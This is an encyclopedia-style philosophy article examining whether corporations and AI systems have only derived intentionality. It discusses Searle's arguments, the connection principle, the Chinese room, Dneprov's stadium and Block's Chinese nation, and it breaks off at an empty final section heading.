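# Derived and original intentionality as an objection to corporate and machine agency

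## The objection and the terms it uses

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief, a wish, a sentence or a picture can be. A sentence on a page is about something only because people use it that way, so philosophers call its intentionality derived. A person's belief seems to be about something without anyone having to use it that way, so its intentionality is called original. The philosopher John Searle and others hold that corporations and computers have only derived intentionality. They conclude that a company or a machine does not really believe or intend anything, and so does not really act, though it may be natural to say that a firm "wants" a merger or that a chess program "plans" an attack.

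### Intentionality

Dennett and Haugeland (1987) start *Intentionality* by noting that beliefs can be about icebergs and films can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. Speaks (2007), in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Intentionality*, adds that the lines on a map of South Bend, Indiana, are about the city's streets, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the amount of petrol in the tank.

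What a thought or word is about need not exist. Children have beliefs about Santa Claus, and Speaks counts the name "Zeus" as a case of intentionality because it purports to pick something out, even though it fails. How one describes the object also matters. Suppose that Jones is the Mad Strangler and that his neighbour does not know it. If she sits next to Jones, she also sits next to the Mad Strangler, but she can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is. Dennett and Haugeland use this example to show that being about something is an odd relation, unlike sitting next to something or working for someone.

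Intentionality, the property of being about something, is easy to confuse with intending, in the everyday sense of having a purpose. Speaks points out that intentions are one example of intentionality among many. An intention to finish an article has intentionality because it is about a future action, but the belief that the weather is dreary also has intentionality and involves no purpose. The objection uses both notions, since it bases a claim about intending and acting on a claim about aboutness.

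The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing else does. Maps and fuel gauges look like counterexamples, since they are about things but are not mental. Speaks thinks the best reply on Brentano's behalf is that only mental phenomena have *original* intentionality, while maps and gauges get theirs from minds. If that reply is correct, original intentionality is a test for having a mind, which is why it matters so much whether a corporation or a computer has it.

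### Original and derived intentionality

On the usual view, which Dennett and Haugeland set out before rejecting it, the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because they belong to a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and wish to communicate them. One detailed theory, described by Speaks, holds that what a speaker means on an occasion depends on the beliefs she intends to produce in her audience through their recognizing that intention. What an expression means in a community then depends on what its speakers mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics reply that people also use language in private thought, where there is no audience to influence. Most philosophers still expect that some explanation of this kind, in which language gets its meaning from minds, will succeed.

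Searle calls unborrowed intentionality "intrinsic". Haugeland (1981) calls it "original intentionality" in *Semantic engines*, an introduction to the computational view of the mind. He reports the thought that a computer's symbols, like smoke signals or writing, mean what people say they mean, so their meaning is "borrowed, hence derivative". Speaks defines original intentionality a little differently, as intentionality that other intentional phenomena do not explain. Some philosophers hold that a belief gets its content from representations in the believer's own brain. Such a belief would lack original intentionality by Speaks's definition, even though no one else contributed to its content. The objection to corporations and machines is about borrowing from *other* minds, so a state has original intentionality in the relevant sense if its aboutness does not come from another mind's use or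 interpretation of it.

Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the contrast between derived and original intentionality with a story about an encyclopedia. A printed encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people designed for their own use. Suppose engineers load its text into a computer and use its index to build an elaborate system that answers typed questions. A naive user might think a person was answering. The natural verdict is that the system is still a tool, that its answers are about things only as a by-product of how people use it, and that its one goal, answering correctly, came from its makers.

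A chess computer has a goal less closely tied to serving its users. Its goal is to beat its human opponent, and perhaps also to conceal its plans or set traps. Some of its internal states represent the current position, and some of its processes explore possible continuations. Most people will still call it a tool or a toy and say that its intentionality is derived. They can then easily conclude that no artifact, however sophisticated, could have the sort of intentionality that people have.

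Dennett and Haugeland fairly call this a "persuasive theme (it is not really an argument)". The story presents each new machine as just another tool, but never identifies the feature of tools that rules out original intentionality. The chess computer also differs from an encyclopedia in a way that might be relevant. Its representation of the board guides its next move, whereas an encyclopedia does nothing with the fact that an entry is about Paris. Anyone who read the chess computer's representation as a weather report could no longer make sense of its moves. Searle does offer grounds for the contrast between original and derived intentionality, based on what running a program can and cannot produce, but the story does not depend on them.

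Haugeland had raised a similar doubt in 1981. He reasoned that, magic aside, original intentionality must depend on a thing's structure and dispositions in relation to its surroundings. Nobody credits a book with the opinions in it, partly because they make no difference to the book. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them against attack and change them in response to counter-evidence, which would suggest that the opinions were its own. This isn't proof, because someone who defends the distinction between original and derived intentionality can reply that the robot merely behaves as if it had opinions, but they must then explain what the robot lacks.

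### Group agents and trained AI systems

A group agent is an organized collective, such as a company, a court or a state, that people treat as having beliefs and goals and acting on them as a unit. Its organization distinguishes it from a crowd. When a board votes to close a factory and the managers carry out the vote, people say the company decided to close it, and they may still say so after every director has left.

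A trained AI system's behaviour comes from numerical parameters that an automatic procedure has adjusted using data or feedback, rather than from rules written out by a programmer. Large language models are the familiar example. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, describes how basic training adjusts a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of human text. In use, the model samples each new token from the probabilities it has computed. Keshet adds that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the stage he describes, but developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, which assigns rewards to the model's own sampled outputs and uses them to adjust its parameters.

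### The objection in numbered premises

The objection that corporations and machines do not act runs as follows.

1. Intentionality is either original or derived.
2. Acting requires beliefs and intentions that have original intentionality.
3. The states of corporations and machines have at most derived intentionality.
4. Therefore neither corporations nor machines act.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The words "at most" in premise 3 allow two accounts of a company's states. On the first, the states really are about something, but they derive this aboutness from the people involved. On the second, talk of such states is only a metaphor, like calling a dry lawn thirsty, and the company has no intentionality at all. Searle calls this second kind of ascription "as-if" intentionality. On both accounts, the company fails the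 test in premise 2.

Keshet gives a recent version for language models. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does, and that such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own. Language models have neither, he argues, so they are not fit subjects of moral responsibility. He illustrates intrinsic intentionality by comparing a person who sees a dog in a yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but if the temperature is really 18°C, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake, because its reading means something only to the people who consult it. His conclusion is narrower than (4), since a reader could accept it and still hold that a language model acts, as small children and animals do, without being morally responsible.

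Premise 2 is the least conspicuous of the three, and the objection depends heavily on it. Suppose that nobody has original intentionality, as Dennett argues from the case of a vending machine that people move from one country to another. Premise 1 would still be true, and all intentionality would be derived. But premise 2 would then imply that no human being has ever acted. Few people would accept that, so a critic who denies original intentionality to everyone must also give up premise 2.

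*Responsibility of Groups*, a journal article on collective responsibility, shows how one might reject premise 2 without taking any view about human minds. It describes companies and similar groups as lacking "intrinsic" mental states but having "extrinsic" ones, which people, mainly the group's own members, collectively attribute to them. This concedes most of premise 3 as it applies to corporations, yet the article still treats such groups as capable of intentional action. It adopts this as a working assumption without arguing for it, so it leaves open whether the position is correct.

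A more radical reply challenges the contrast in premise 1. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) identifies intentionality with the existence of a finite structure that generates correct and independent outputs over some domain. Brains and trained language models can both contain such a structure, so the paper rejects the division into original and derived intentionality for both. This identification rests on the paper's account of knowledge, and a follower of Searle will deny that correct output amounts to knowing, which shifts the dispute from intentionality to knowledge.

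Premise 3 is about the beliefs and intentions behind a system's output. A language model's sentences may be about things even if the model itself believes nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of treating AI systems as human, discusses a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Grindrod. He borrows from Ruth Millikan the idea that a linguistic form has intentionality when it performs its function by means of a mapping between the form and some state of the world. Language models use such a mapping to produce words, so in his view they have linguistic intentionality. The survey replies that, even if this is right, it does not show that the model performs the mapping intentionally, and so gives no reason to ascribe mental properties to it. The reply is sound on this point, and meaningful output is weak evidence against premise 3.

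### What "derived" can mean

The word "derived" is ambiguous, and several of the arguments for and against premise 3 depend on the ambiguity. *Symbols, Computation* (2012), a critical study of the computational theory of mind, finds two meanings in the writings of Searle and of Kenneth Sayre, another critic of that theory. On the causal reading, X has a meaning derivatively if Y has the same meaning and Y's having it at least partly causes X to have it. On the conceptual reading, "meaningful" stands for one property when applied to mental states and a different one when applied to symbols. Calling food healthy means that it contributes to the health of a body, and calling a symbol meaningful similarly means that it stands in some relation to a meaningful mental state.

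The causal reading counts too many states as derived to support the objection. A teacher believes that Napoleon was exiled to Elba and tells a pupil, who comes to believe it too. The teacher's belief is part of the cause of the pupil's belief, so by the definition the pupil's belief has derived meaning. Yet nobody would deny that the pupil really believes it. The fact that another mind helped cause a state therefore cannot be enough to disqualify it as a real belief.

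For corporations and machines it helps to separate three ways in which a thing can depend on minds:

- **Derived in origin:** a mind made it.
- **Derived in content:** what it is about depends on how other minds now use or interpret it.
- **Derived in existence:** it would cease to exist without minds to sustain it.

A child whose parents planned her and conceived her with a clinic's help is derived in origin, because other minds brought her about on purpose. But no one's interpretation determines what her beliefs are about, and she would still exist if everyone stopped thinking of her.

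An object can have derived content without depending on people for its existence. Suppose two villages treat a boulder left by a glacier as the boundary between their pastures. The boulder means "boundary" only because the villagers take it that way, but no mind made it, and it would still exist after they had all died.

A recession is derived in existence, because it consists of people earning, lending and spending less than they did and could not occur without them. It need not be anyone's creation, and it is not about anything, so it has no content for an interpreter to supply. It can go on for months before anyone thinks the economy is in recession.

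With ordinary sentences and maps, there is no need to separate derivation in origin from derivation in content, because people both make them and give them their meaning. Dennett and Haugeland, reporting the traditional view, say that representations depend for their intentionality on being "the creations and tools" of creatures with minds. Being a creation makes a representation derived in origin, and being used as a tool makes it derived in content. The difference begins to matter with the chess computer. Engineers made it, but it takes a further argument to show that its internal states are about the board only because people interpret them that way. *Machine Intentions* considers, and pushes back against, a parallel idea about agency, that a machine built to a design specification has only a derived kind of agency. There too, the fact that someone designed the machine is not enough to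 settle whose action it performs.

A firm would no longer exist if its directors, employees, customers and the courts all stopped treating it as one. It does not follow that the firm's beliefs are whatever these people suppose them to be, any more than the depth of a recession is whatever economists suppose it to be. With companies there is also the complication that the firm's own members do most of the interpreting, and it is not obvious that they count as "other minds" in the way that a book's reader does.

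Premise 3 is the claim that other minds supply whatever the states of an AI system or a company are about. The objection needs this claim about content in addition to the plain facts that a trained AI system is derived in origin and that a company is derived in existence and usually in origin too.

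## Searle on why artifacts have only borrowed meaning

Premise 3 of the objection needs an argument that the content of a machine's states comes from other minds, and Searle's is the best known. He developed it between *Intentionality* (1983) and *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Readers can accept some of its claims about sentences, tools, programs and consciousness while rejecting others.

### Three ways to ascribe thirst

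In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle compares three statements. In the first, a man who has drunk nothing all day says he is thirsty. In the second, he says his lawn is thirsty because he has not watered it for a week. In the third, he says a French sentence means "I am very thirsty".

The statement that the man is thirsty is literally true because he has a conscious feeling, and that feeling has intentionality because it involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intentionality intrinsic. The statement that the lawn is thirsty is a figure of speech, since the lawn is merely in a condition in which a person would be thirsty. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, which is not a kind of intentionality. The statement about the French sentence is literally true, because the sentence does have that meaning. But the same words could have meant something else, or nothing, and they mean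 what they do because French speakers use them to express their own states. Searle therefore calls the sentence's intentionality derived.

Searle stipulates that an intentional state is intrinsic if it is the real thing, as opposed to an appearance of it or a result of someone else's use. His examples include wanting a cold beer and seeing boats on a lake. He sets aside another sense of "intrinsic", which often means "not relational". In that sense, the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth.

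Calling a machine's intentionality derived is a weaker charge than calling it as-if. A map has derived meaning and can be wrong about where a road runs, while a lawn, which has only as-if intentionality, cannot be wrong about anything. A defender of machines must answer the charge of derived intentionality by showing that the content does not depend on users, and the charge of as-if intentionality by showing that there is any content at all.

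Searle makes both charges against computers, but about different features. He treats talk of a computer's "memory" as harmless metaphor, like saying that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature. But the words on a computer's screen do mean something to the people who read them, just as words on paper do.

Searle thinks that denying the difference between intrinsic and as-if intentionality leads to absurd conclusions. He quotes a pharmacology journal article that attributes intelligence and decision-making to the gut, and asks whether anyone really sees no difference in principle between this "gut brain" and the brain. He also argues that if behaving as if one had desires were enough for having them, everything in the universe would have a mind, since even a falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule S = ½gt² to get there.

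This is a good argument against taking every such description literally, but it does not show which ones should be taken literally. Saying that the stone wants to reach the centre of the earth adds nothing to the law of falling bodies, whereas saying that a chess computer wants to protect its queen lets an opponent predict its moves without knowing its circuits. A critic can therefore deny that stones and lawns have desires and still doubt that the chess computer belongs with them. Searle admits marginal cases, such as grasshoppers and fleas.

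### How sentences get conditions of satisfaction

A belief's condition of satisfaction is whatever would make it true, and a desire's is whatever would fulfil it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John* (1998), Searle holds that speech acts get their conditions of satisfaction from those of the corresponding psychological states. Suppose Ana believes it is raining and says so. Rain would make her belief true, and she intends the sounds she makes to be true in the same case. This intention gives the sounds their condition of satisfaction. The same sounds made by wind in a pipe would have none, because nobody would have meant anything by them.

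Searle explains language in terms of the mind, never the reverse. Klawitter, in *Intentionality of perception*, quotes the assumption behind Searle's 1983 book, that "the philosophy of language is a branch of the philosophy of mind".

Searle thinks a mental state depends on other mental states for its content. A desire to eat a good meal at a local restaurant depends on a network of beliefs, such as that restaurants serve meals and that people can buy them. Because these beliefs still leave open what counts as a meal or as eating, Searle concludes that people also need a background of abilities and know-how that are not about anything. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein, a picture of a man walking uphill that could equally show him sliding backwards down. Nothing in the picture determines which reading is correct, and Searle thinks the same is true of intentional states in general.

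A person's desire, like a sentence, depends on other things for its content. But those things are the person's own beliefs and abilities, whereas a sentence depends on its users. Defenders of machines can reply that a robot's states also get their content from its other states and its practical skills. To resist them, Searle needs a reason why the robot's skills cannot give its states content as a person's can.

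### What makes something a screwdriver

On Searle's view, people also give artifacts their functions. Kroes's *Screwdriver Philosophy* (2003) sets out and criticizes this part of the theory, which comes from Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). An object's mass and chemical composition do not depend on what anyone thinks, but whether it is a screwdriver is observer-relative, because it is one only in relation to people who use it, make it or regard it as one. Whether an object is a screwdriver is still a fact that anyone can check, not a mere opinion.

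Searle extends the claim to every function, including biological ones. The heart pumps blood regardless of what anyone thinks, but he argues that calling pumping its *function* assumes that survival is valuable. It also sets a standard by which a heart that does not pump is malfunctioning, whereas in physical terms that heart is just a muscle moving differently.

Searle connects meaning to function by treating representing as one of the functions that people assign. Kroes reports that Searle's examples include landmarks and the sentence "Snow is white", which he groups with status functions such as being money. If every function comes from observers, and an artifact represents something only because it has the function of representing it, then its content comes from observers too.

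Both assumptions can be challenged. Supporters of teleosemantics, theories that base content on selected or learned functions, say that the heart's function is whatever past hearts did that explains why hearts exist now. History then fixes the function, without anyone having to judge that survival is good. The chess computer's states also track the board whether or not anyone has assigned them that job, so a defender of the argument needs to show that they could represent the board only by assignment.

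Kroes finds a problem with Searle's account even for simple tools. Searle writes that there is no real doubt whether something is a screwdriver, because its physical features enable it to work as one. But a coin can turn a screw too, and Searle agrees that a coin is not a screwdriver. Physical features therefore cannot distinguish what a tool is for from a use that someone happens to find for it. One could appeal to the designers, who meant the coin to be money, but Kroes asks why their intentions should count for more than those of manufacturers and users, and he finds no answer in Searle.

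Kroes also raises the opposite worry, that if physical make-up alone settles whether something is a screwdriver, then calling it one seems to add nothing to the statement that it will drive screws under suitable conditions. The observer would then have no real part. Kroes thinks malfunction gives the observer one. As a screwdriver wears down, it becomes a bad screwdriver and eventually stops being one, and people cannot say how far this has gone without appealing to a purpose. So he agrees with Searle that functions involve intentionality, but complains that Searle has not explained how it combines with physical structure.

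That gap matters for machines. Suppose engineers design a program's output score to rank loan applicants, but bank staff read it as the probability of repayment. If the score's meaning is derived, it is unclear whose reading fixes it. The coin example also shows that an object's abilities do not come from anyone's attitudes, since the coin could turn the screw before anyone thought of using it that way. Searle has good reason to say that people decide what a machine is for, but his position is weaker if what the machine's states are about depends on what it can do.

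### Why even a program needs an observer

In his 1980 Chinese room argument, Searle claimed that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. He took for granted that a computer at least manipulates symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) calls that assumption a mistake and argues that a physical object has syntax, or symbols arranged by rules, only in relation to an observer.

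Searle starts from the mathematician Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine, which writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape according to instructions. In a home computer, the 0s and 1s are physical states that people treat as those digits. Engineers might assign the digits to levels of 4 and 7 volts, but they could also use water pipes, or cats that strain at a leash and pull open a gate. A carburettor, by contrast, has to produce a particular physical effect, so nobody suggests making one out of pigeons. Because anything that people can treat as a symbol will do for computing, Searle concludes that being a symbol is not a physical property like mass.

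Searle's most notorious example is the wall behind him. He says the movements of its molecules contain a pattern with the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so on the textbook definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. Preston distinguishes this argument, that everything computes, from the more fundamental claim that syntax is observer-relative. The distinction is useful because Searle concedes that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations among a program's states. A real word processor would have shown a different letter if the user had pressed a different key, and the wall has no such relation between input and output.

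Searle thinks the stricter definition does not affect the more fundamental claim. Explorers might find a rock naturally shaped like a chair, but it would not function as a chair until someone used it or regarded it as one. Likewise, scientists might find the same pattern of events in a brain as in a computer running a text editor, but the brain would not be running the editor unless someone interpreted the pattern that way.

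Cognitive scientists commonly reply that a complex operation breaks down into simpler ones until no intelligent interpreter is left. A computer multiplies six by eight by repeated addition, adds by operating on binary digits, and at the lowest level only switches between 0 and 1. Searle answers that the lowest level consists of 0s and 1s only for someone who reads the voltages that way. The user does this for an ordinary computer, but a brain has no user.

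People explain a computer's behaviour by its program, for example by saying that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running one text editor and not another. Searle compares this to explaining why a book opens with a remark about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. The explanation works because it refers to the intentions of whoever wrote the text.

The comparison to a rock is convincing if "computing" means a use people make of an object, but less so if it means a kind of causal organization, because Searle grants that such patterns exist and that scientists could discover them. A defender of machine minds can accept Searle's use of the word "syntax" and still argue that content depends on the machine's organization and its links to its surroundings, neither of which is observer-relative. Searle's best reply to this argument relies on consciousness.

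### The connection principle

At any moment most of a person's beliefs are unconscious. A man in dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. The insulation around his nerve fibres is not conscious either, and his mind could not work properly without it, but it is not about anything. Searle asks what makes the belief mental when the insulation is not. He answers with what he calls the connection principle, that every unconscious intentional state is in principle accessible to consciousness. His argument, slightly condensed, has five steps:

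1. Unconscious beliefs and desires have real intentionality, not as-if intentionality.
2. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape, meaning that it represents its object under some aspects and not others.
3. No facts about behaviour or the nervous system, described in third-person terms, amount to an aspectual shape.
4. While a state is unconscious, the only relevant facts are facts about the nervous system.
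5. So an unconscious state is intentional only because the brain has the capacity to cause a conscious thought with that aspectual shape.

The example of water illustrates steps 2 and 3. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, perhaps because he has never heard of hydrogen. But every movement that takes him towards water also takes him towards H₂O, so his movements do not show which he wants. If he answers yes to "Do you want water?" and no to "Do you want H₂O?", his answers help only if one already knows what he means by the words. In Searle's view, a perfect brain scanner would not settle the question either, since its operator would still need a law connecting neuron firings with the desire for water.

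The capacity in step 5 is like a poison's power to harm, which the poison has even while it is in the bottle. Repression or brain damage may block the capacity. The principle excludes states that could not become conscious even in principle, and Searle thinks these include many of the unconscious rules postulated by linguists and psychologists.

Searle applies this argument to machines in his reply to the philosopher Ned Block, who asked why a creature could not have intentional states without consciousness. Searle imagines building one that seeks water. Its makers could program it to say that it wants water and not H₂O, but its words would be open to more than one interpretation. He draws on W. V. Quine, who argued that all the facts about a speaker's behaviour leave open whether a word means "rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". Searle says that if the creature is not conscious,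 there is no fact about which meaning its words have. Its states would therefore lack aspectual shape, which he thinks intentionality requires. The same reasoning would rule out intentional states in a company, unless its members' conscious thoughts can count as its own.

Step 1 is plausible, because a repressed hatred could hardly explain how a man treats his father if it were only a metaphor. Step 2 is largely undisputed. Step 4 is more controversial than it looks, because many philosophers hold that the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings and history. On their view, the facts about the sleeping man include his past dealings with maps and with people who talked about Denver. Searle rejects this view, but anyone who accepts it will think his list of facts is incomplete.

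The argument depends most on step 3. Searle accepts that what happens in the brain is causally sufficient for any mental fact. He shows that a description of neurons is not yet a description of a desire. But a description of air molecules is not yet a description of a thunderstorm either, and the storm is nothing more than what the molecules do. There are also more third-person facts than the example of water suggests. Someone who has never heard of hydrogen has information that links water to thirst and taps but not to chemistry, and a machine could store information in the same way. Searle can answer that this information too is open to rival interpretations. But Quine meant his argument to apply to everybody. Searle exempts conscious speakers because he thinks it evident that their words have definite meanings, but he does not explain how being conscious gives their words those meanings.

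The phrase "in principle" also raises a difficulty. Searle considers people who seek water and have the same brain state as everyone else who wants it, but who can never become conscious of wanting it. He replies that something must be blocking the state, which is still of a type that can cause conscious desire. Critics objected by imagining people who are conscious of the grammatical rules that linguists postulate, and whose brain state when they apply a rule is the same as ours. By Searle's reasoning, our own use of the rule would be in principle conscious but blocked, so his principle would no longer exclude the states he wanted it to exclude.

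In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore look for a version of the principle that is plausible and also conflicts with cognitive science, as Searle intends. A version that requires only that *some* thought with the same content could be conscious is too weak, because any linguist who consciously thinks about a rule of grammar satisfies it. To conflict with cognitive science, the principle must require that the very same unconscious state could have been conscious.

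Fodor and Lepore doubt that an unconscious mental state could always have been a conscious one. What makes a state a belief, a doubt or a desire depends at least partly on its effects, and becoming conscious changes those effects. Their example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. On one theory, each word a person knows has a mental representation with a level of activation, and the word comes to mind when that level passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the representation still influences guesses, which tend to have the right first letter and number of syllables. Above it, the effects are very different. Perhaps, then, no event of having the word on the tip of one's tongue could have been an event of consciously remembering it. Similarly, they say, a whisper and a shout can have the same content, but a particular shout could probably not have been a whisper.

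This objection damages Searle's case against cognitive science more than his case against machines. To exclude machines that could never be conscious, he needs only the weaker claim that a creature incapable of consciousness has no intentional states, which Fodor and Lepore accept is plausible at first sight. Their other complaint applies to both cases. Searle relies on consciousness because he can think of nothing else that would separate original intentionality from imitations, but they complain that he gives no more reason to choose consciousness than the humidity or the time of day. Until someone explains why content requires consciousness, the principle gives us reason to doubt that unconscious machines have original intentionality, but doesn't prove that they lack it.

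### Biological naturalism

Searle's general view of the mind, which he calls biological naturalism, is that brain processes cause mental states, and that these states are higher-level features of the brain, as liquidity is a feature of water. He therefore considers intentionality as biological as digestion. When a person sees an approaching car, light striking the retina sets off electrochemical reactions that end in a conscious visual experience. A computer model of vision might end by printing the sentence "There is a car coming toward me". Searle says that confusing the model with the experience is like confusing a weather program with a hurricane.

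Searle allows that people might one day build a conscious machine, as they have built artificial hearts, if they could reproduce the relevant causal powers of the brain. He denies that running a program is enough to reproduce them. His conclusion that artifacts have only borrowed meaning therefore applies to books, thermostats and programmed computers, but would not apply to an artificial brain that did whatever real brains do to cause consciousness.

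Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the idea that thinking is computation, objected in 1980 that Searle had not explained why biochemistry should matter. Fodor could see how a thought's causal connection to a tree might help make it a thought about the tree, but not how being made of hydrocarbons could help, unless only hydrocarbons can be connected to trees in that way. Searle can reply that causal connections are everywhere, and that a footprint is connected to a foot without having a thought about it.

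Fodor agreed with Searle that artifacts have only derived intentionality, and on that ground he dismissed Dennett's example of a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc as a coin. Fred Dretske, who tried to explain content in terms of information, similarly wrote in 1985 that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to membership in the society of rational agents. Both believed that a state's content depends on its causal or informational links to the world, so they could not appeal to biology as Searle did. They had to show that a machine's states cannot have the right links.

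## The Chinese room, the Chinese nation and other systems made of people

Several well-known arguments about machine minds imagine people doing the work of a computer's parts. These imagined systems are also organizations, in which each person does a small part of a task that nobody performs alone. They can therefore help to show whether a firm's states have content of their own, although real employees, unlike the people imagined, usually know what they are working on.

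### The man in the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things, which he called "strong AI". His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. People can tell that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out, and Schank's program could give similar answers.

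Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers. With practice he answers the Chinese questions as well as a native speaker. He also answers questions about English stories, and readers outside find both sets of answers equally good. But he understands the English stories, while the Chinese ones are meaningless squiggles to him. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that no computer understands the stories merely by running it.

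Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the reasoning in steps:

1. Computer programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents, so thoughts can be about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not by itself enough for content.
4. Therefore running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

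Searle intends the Chinese room to establish step 3. In his 1980 article, he adds that any intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of their programmers and users.

Researchers at Berkeley gave Searle what he calls the systems reply. They conceded that the man does not understand Chinese, but said that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, his scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Searle infers that the system does not understand it either, because everything in the system is in the man.

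Some defenders of the systems reply say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the two are too different for both to count as understanding a language. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

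Searle's memorizing answer assumes that if a person lacks a mental state, then every part of him lacks it. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* mentions, for a different purpose, people with sentient parasites. Such cases cast doubt on the assumption, because a parasite could be in pain while its host feels fine. A parasite is arguably not a real part of its host, but a defender of the systems reply can say the same of the memorized Chinese system and the person who memorized it. Searle's stronger complaint is that his critics credit the system with understanding only because it gives the right answers, when the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. This complaint leaves the systems reply without support, but does not refute it.

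### The stadium and the gym

A forerunner of the idea appears in Dneprov's (1961) Soviet science fiction story *The Game*, in which the 1,400 delegates to a congress of young mathematicians spend a Sunday in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another. The narrator cuts each number he receives to its first four digits and passes these on. By the third hour he has handled at least seventy numbers and does not know what they are for.

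The next day Professor Zarubin, who organized the game, tells the delegates that they spent four hours acting as the parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer, and translated one sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The Georgian delegation served as the memory, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar, and the Russian team had the dictionary. None of the 1,400 delegates speaks Portuguese. One word came out as gibberish. Zarubin attributes the error to somebody leaving early, and the narrator remembers a bored student who left.

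Zarubin concludes from the game that machines cannot think. A delegate named Golovin objects that the players had all been acting like neurons, and that nobody believes a single neuron has thoughts. Zarubin replies that the air in the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to anyone there.

Golovin gives up too soon. No neuron understands Portuguese, yet Portuguese speakers do, so a system can understand something that none of its parts understands. Zarubin needs a further reason why the delegates could not combine to produce understanding as neurons do. He says that thought is a higher form of motion of living matter, but that would exclude only the Ural, since the delegates were living matter.

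All the delegates in the stadium could read Russian, so any of them would have understood the translation if shown it as words, but their knowledge of Russian had no effect on the output. In this respect the stadium is more like a real organization than the Chinese room is, because members of an organization may understand a subject well while the organization makes no use of their understanding.

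In 1990, Searle proposed his own example of a system made of people, in reply to Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who thought that networks modelled on the brain might escape his argument. He imagines a "Chinese gym", a hall of many men who speak only English and who carry out the operations of a neural network's nodes and connections. He says that the system as a whole has no way to learn what the Chinese words mean. One man could do the same computation alone, step by step, so in Searle's view running it in parallel makes no difference.

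The Churchlands suggest that a large enough gym might have mental features that no individual in it has, as a brain has features that its neurons lack. Searle agrees that this is possible, but says that it has nothing to do with computation. His argument rules out a group, such as a firm, having a mind *merely because* its members carry out a program, but it leaves open that an organized group might have a mind for some other reason.

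### The nation of China

Block's 1978 thought experiment resembles the gym, but he aimed it at a different theory, functionalism. Functionalists hold that a mental state, such as pain, is the state it is because of its causal role, meaning its relations to a creature's inputs, outputs and other states. Block illustrates the idea with a drinks machine that charges ten cents. In its first state, a ten-cent coin makes it release a drink, and a five-cent coin moves it to its second state. In its second state, another five-cent coin makes it release a drink and return to the first. These relations are all there is to being in either state, so the machine's parts could be made of anything. Functionalists make the same sort of claim about people, using a vastly longer table of states, but they don't think that the drinks machine has desires.

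Block imagines a body that looks like a particular person's but has a hollow head full of little men. Each man carries out one line of the table. For instance, when the card on the wall shows G and light 17 comes on, one of them presses button 191 and changes the card to M. In a more realistic version, the government of China persuades a billion citizens to do these jobs for an hour. Two-way radios connect them to one another and to the artificial body, and satellites display the current state where everyone can see it.

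For that hour the system has the person's functional organization, so functionalism implies that it also has the person's mental states. Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt whether it has any, and especially whether it has experiences, that is, whether there is something it is like to be the system. If it has no mental states, then being in pain takes more than having a state with the right causal role. He therefore accuses functionalism of "liberalism", meaning that it ascribes minds to things that lack them.

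*Four Challenges to Functionalism* grants that the example is unrealistic, since China has too few people, the process would be too slow, and the citizens would get bored and careless, but treats it as intelligible, so it is fair to ask whether the system would have mental states. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, the Churchlands pressed the point about numbers by calculating that it would take at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 homunculi to represent the complexity of a mind. Nobody can picture such a collection, and our reaction to a billion people with radios may be a poor guide to it.

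Block concedes that such intuitions are fallible, but he supports his own by arguing that the system's screams and winces are no evidence of pain, because the best explanation of them is that its makers designed it to imitate a person. This argument does not apply to a firm, since nobody builds a firm to imitate a person. However, defenders of corporate agency cannot claim that a firm has the same functional organization as a person, which the Chinese system has by stipulation.

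Block mainly doubts that the Chinese system has experiences, but a state might be about something even if having it feels like nothing. One could consistently say that the system feels nothing when its artificial body burns a hand, yet believes that the stove is hot. Only someone who ties content to consciousness, as Searle does with his connection principle, has to reject this.

### A claims department with two kinds of clerk

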